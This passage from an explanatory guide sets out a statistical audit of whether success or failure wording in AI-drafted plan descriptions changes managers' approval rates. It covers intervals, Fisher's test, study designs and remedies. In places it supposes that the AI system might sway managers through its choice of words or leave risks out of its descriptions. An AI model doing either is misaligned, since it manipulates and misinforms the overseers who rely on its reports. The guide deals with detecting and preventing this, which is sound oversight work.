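By the end of the year, the managers have approved 99 of 150 plans in wording A (66%) and 81 of 150 in wording B (54%). The average wording effect is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 23. The effect exceeds 10 points and the interval excludes zero, so the verdict is "sensitive".

The effect on the company could still be small or very large. For 300 plans a year, the interval corresponds to between 3 and 68 extra approvals. About 40% of the interval lies below the 10-point margin, so the audit hasn't shown that the true effect exceeds 10 points. Showing that would require the whole interval to lie above 10, which would take an observed difference of about 21 points. Campbell and Gustafson call results like this significant but imprecise, and suggest that a larger study may be necessary to learn whether the effect is big enough to matter.

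The verdict is also fragile. With two fewer approvals in wording A, the interval would include zero and the verdict would be "undetermined".

The results for each manager are even less certain:

| Manager | Approved in A | Approved in B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 12 points |
| 2 | 18 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 24 points |
| 3 | 17 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 4 points |
| 4 | 16 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 12 points |
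| 5 | 15 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 24 points |
| 6 | 12 of 25 | 13 of 25 | −4 points |

The verdict applies to the six managers as a group and doesn't justify singling out managers 2 and 5 for training. Each manager's difference has an interval of roughly 27 points either side, so every individual result is undetermined. If wording affected all six equally, chance alone would typically spread their results at least this widely.

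### Why the repeats give no verdict

The managers reversed their decisions on 6 of the 20 reworded repeats (30%) and 2 of the 20 identical ones (10%). The difference is 20 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 43. That is too uncertain to be more alarming than the 12-point main result, even though the difference is larger.

Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would produce a split this uneven. There were eight reversals among the 40 repeats. If wording made no difference, each repeat would be equally likely to be one of the eight, and the probability that at least six of them would fall among the 20 reworded plans is

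[C(20,6) × C(20,2) + C(20,7) × C(20,1) + C(20,8)] / C(40,8) ≈ 0.12

Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to 0.24, so a split of 6 to 2 is unremarkable. With two reversals among the identical repeats, the reworded repeats would have needed nine for a p-value below 0.05. Even if the true reversal rates were 30% for reworded repeats and 10% for identical ones, an audit with 20 of each would detect the difference only about one time in four.

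The 300 real plans support a verdict because they far outnumber the repeats and the protocol named them as the main evidence. The effect measured by the repeats is also harder to detect. As an earlier section showed, the excess is the average squared change in a plan's chance of approval. If wording A raised every plan's chance by 12 points, the excess would be only 0.12², or 1.4 points. For the excess to be 20 points, wording would typically have to move a plan's chance by about 45 points, up for some plans and down for others. The company can't tell from 40 repeats which of these is closer to the truth.

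The repeats still narrow the range of possible reversal rates. The approval rates alone allowed anything from 12% to 80%. Six reversals in 20 repeats suggest a rate between about 15% and 52%, though some of those reversals are noise.

### A recognised repeat and a faulty pair

Suppose manager 1 says afterwards that she recognised one of the reworded repeats in June and gave the same verdict as before to be consistent. The auditor keeps the plan in the count and checks how much her answer could have changed the result. If she would otherwise have reversed her verdict, the split would have been 7 to 2 and the p-value about 0.13, so the result from the repeats would still be inconclusive.

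The recognition could also affect the main result, even though that result uses only real plans. If manager 1 guessed in June that the audit was about wording, she may have read her plans differently for the rest of the year. If wording had no effect on her verdicts after June, which are about a twelfth of the total, the average effect on the other plans would be about 13 points instead of 12. But if she told the other five managers, half the year's verdicts could be affected, and the auditor would have to report the results before and after June separately.

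A faulty pair of descriptions can distort the result more. Suppose the reader who rechecks the texts finds 30 plans for which wording A leaves out a risk that wording B states. Managers approved 14 of the 15 plans they saw in wording A, and 5 of the other 15, which they saw in wording B.

The protocol requires the auditor to drop all 30. Managers approved 85 of the remaining 135 in wording A (63%) and 76 of the remaining 135 in wording B (56%). The difference falls to about 7 points, with an interval from −5 to 18, and the verdict changes from "sensitive" to "undetermined". Half of the extra approvals in wording A came from plans where managers hadn't been told about a risk.

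Dropping these plans doesn't bias the comparison, because the reader judged only the texts and the auditor removed each faulty pair regardless of which wording the manager had seen. If the AI system's own descriptions left out those risks, managers have been approving plans without knowing what could go wrong, and the company should act on that immediately.

### Choosing a design for other situations

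The freight company has enough plans and managers to combine two designs. Other organisations may have to choose:

| Situation | Design | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One decider, many plans | Draw a wording for each plan and add hidden repeats several weeks later | The result applies only to that person |
| Many deciders, few plans | Show each plan to several deciders, half in each wording, using mirrored sets | The plans may be unusually sensitive to wording |
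| Many deciders, many plans | Draw a wording for each plan and add some repeats, as the freight company did | Few repeats leave the reversal rate uncertain |
| Rare decisions, such as eight a year | Draw wordings at random and use a randomisation test, or agree on one protocol with other organisations and pool the results | Alone, the audit can detect only an extreme effect |
| Approval above about 95% | Select plans that deciders often reject, ask for confidence scores, and plant some flawed plans in both wordings | The result overstates the effect on ordinary plans |

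Hidden repeats suit neither rare decisions, which managers remember, nor queues where deciders approve almost everything.

### What to do after each verdict

If the verdict is "sensitive", the company knows that wording affects its approvals but not which wording leads to better decisions. Managers reject more plans when they read wording B, but that isn't enough reason to adopt it, because some of the rejected plans may be good. Planting sound and flawed plans in both wordings would show which wording helps managers tell them apart.

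The simplest remedy is to show both wordings together, for example "a 95% chance of working and a 5% chance of failing". In DeKay's experiment, this cut the gap from about 24 points to 10, and the remaining gap was statistically significant in three of his four topics. The same proportional reduction would lower the freight company's gap to about 5 points.

Showing more than two figures could make the description more confusing. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 28 studies of how to describe treatments. In one, people who saw four different statistics for the same survival benefit were more confused than people who saw only one. The review rated that study's quality as low, and the study compared types of statistic, not positive and negative wordings, but it is still a reason to keep the description short.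 The company also shouldn't choose a format by asking managers which one they like, because in another of the studies 25 of 26 participants preferred the positive wording alone.

A stronger remedy is to standardise the description. The AI system fills in a form with the action, the cost, both probabilities and the worst outcome, and software inserts the entries into sentences worded the same way for every plan. Managers may still be sensitive to wording, but the AI system can no longer exploit this by choosing its words. The form must also require an entry for risks, or the system could still leave a risk out.

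For the most dangerous plans, the company could ask two managers to read different wordings, decide separately, and then discuss any disagreement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires two people to separately confirm the results of certain identification systems. Using two managers doubles the work, and they may disagree for reasons unrelated to wording.

If the verdict is "within the margin", the company can keep its current descriptions. It should report the interval and the margin instead of claiming that wording has no effect. The verdict covers only the two wordings in the audit, so the AI system could still sway managers in some other way, such as by mentioning the benefits first.

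The company shouldn't treat an "undetermined" verdict as a pass. It can collect more evidence and state both probabilities in the meantime, since that takes almost no effort. But adding a second year of plans and testing all 600 at the 5% level would raise the risk of a false alarm to about 8%. The company can avoid this by writing a new protocol and analysing the second year's plans separately.

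Alternatively, it can plan from the start to look at the results after each of two years, with a stricter threshold of about 0.029 each time. The freight company's 12-point effect had a p-value of 0.033, so it would have narrowly missed that threshold after the first year.

### Testing again

Langer and colleagues say that how often to repeat such tests is an unsolved problem, and mention updates to the AI system and changes of staff as possible triggers. The freight company could also repeat the audit when it introduces a new description form or when the approval rate shifts by a large amount. If it updates the AI system every few months, no version will last long enough for a full audit. The auditor should then log which version drafted each plan and check whether the effect changes after an update, although this would only detect a large change.

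Comparing two annual results is a weak test of whether a remedy worked. If the effect fell from 12 points to 5 after the company introduced its form, the interval for the 7-point improvement would extend about 16 points either side. A better test is to introduce the form gradually, choosing at random which plans use it, and to keep varying the wording in both groups. To measure the improvement precisely, the company would need several years of plans or help from other companies that use the same form.

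Once every plan uses the form, the company can keep a small audit running permanently. Software can decide at random whether each description gives the chance of success or the chance of failure first. Managers get the same facts either way, and nobody has to write a second text. After a little over three years, the company would have the 500 plans in each group that it needs for a good chance of showing that the order doesn't matter.
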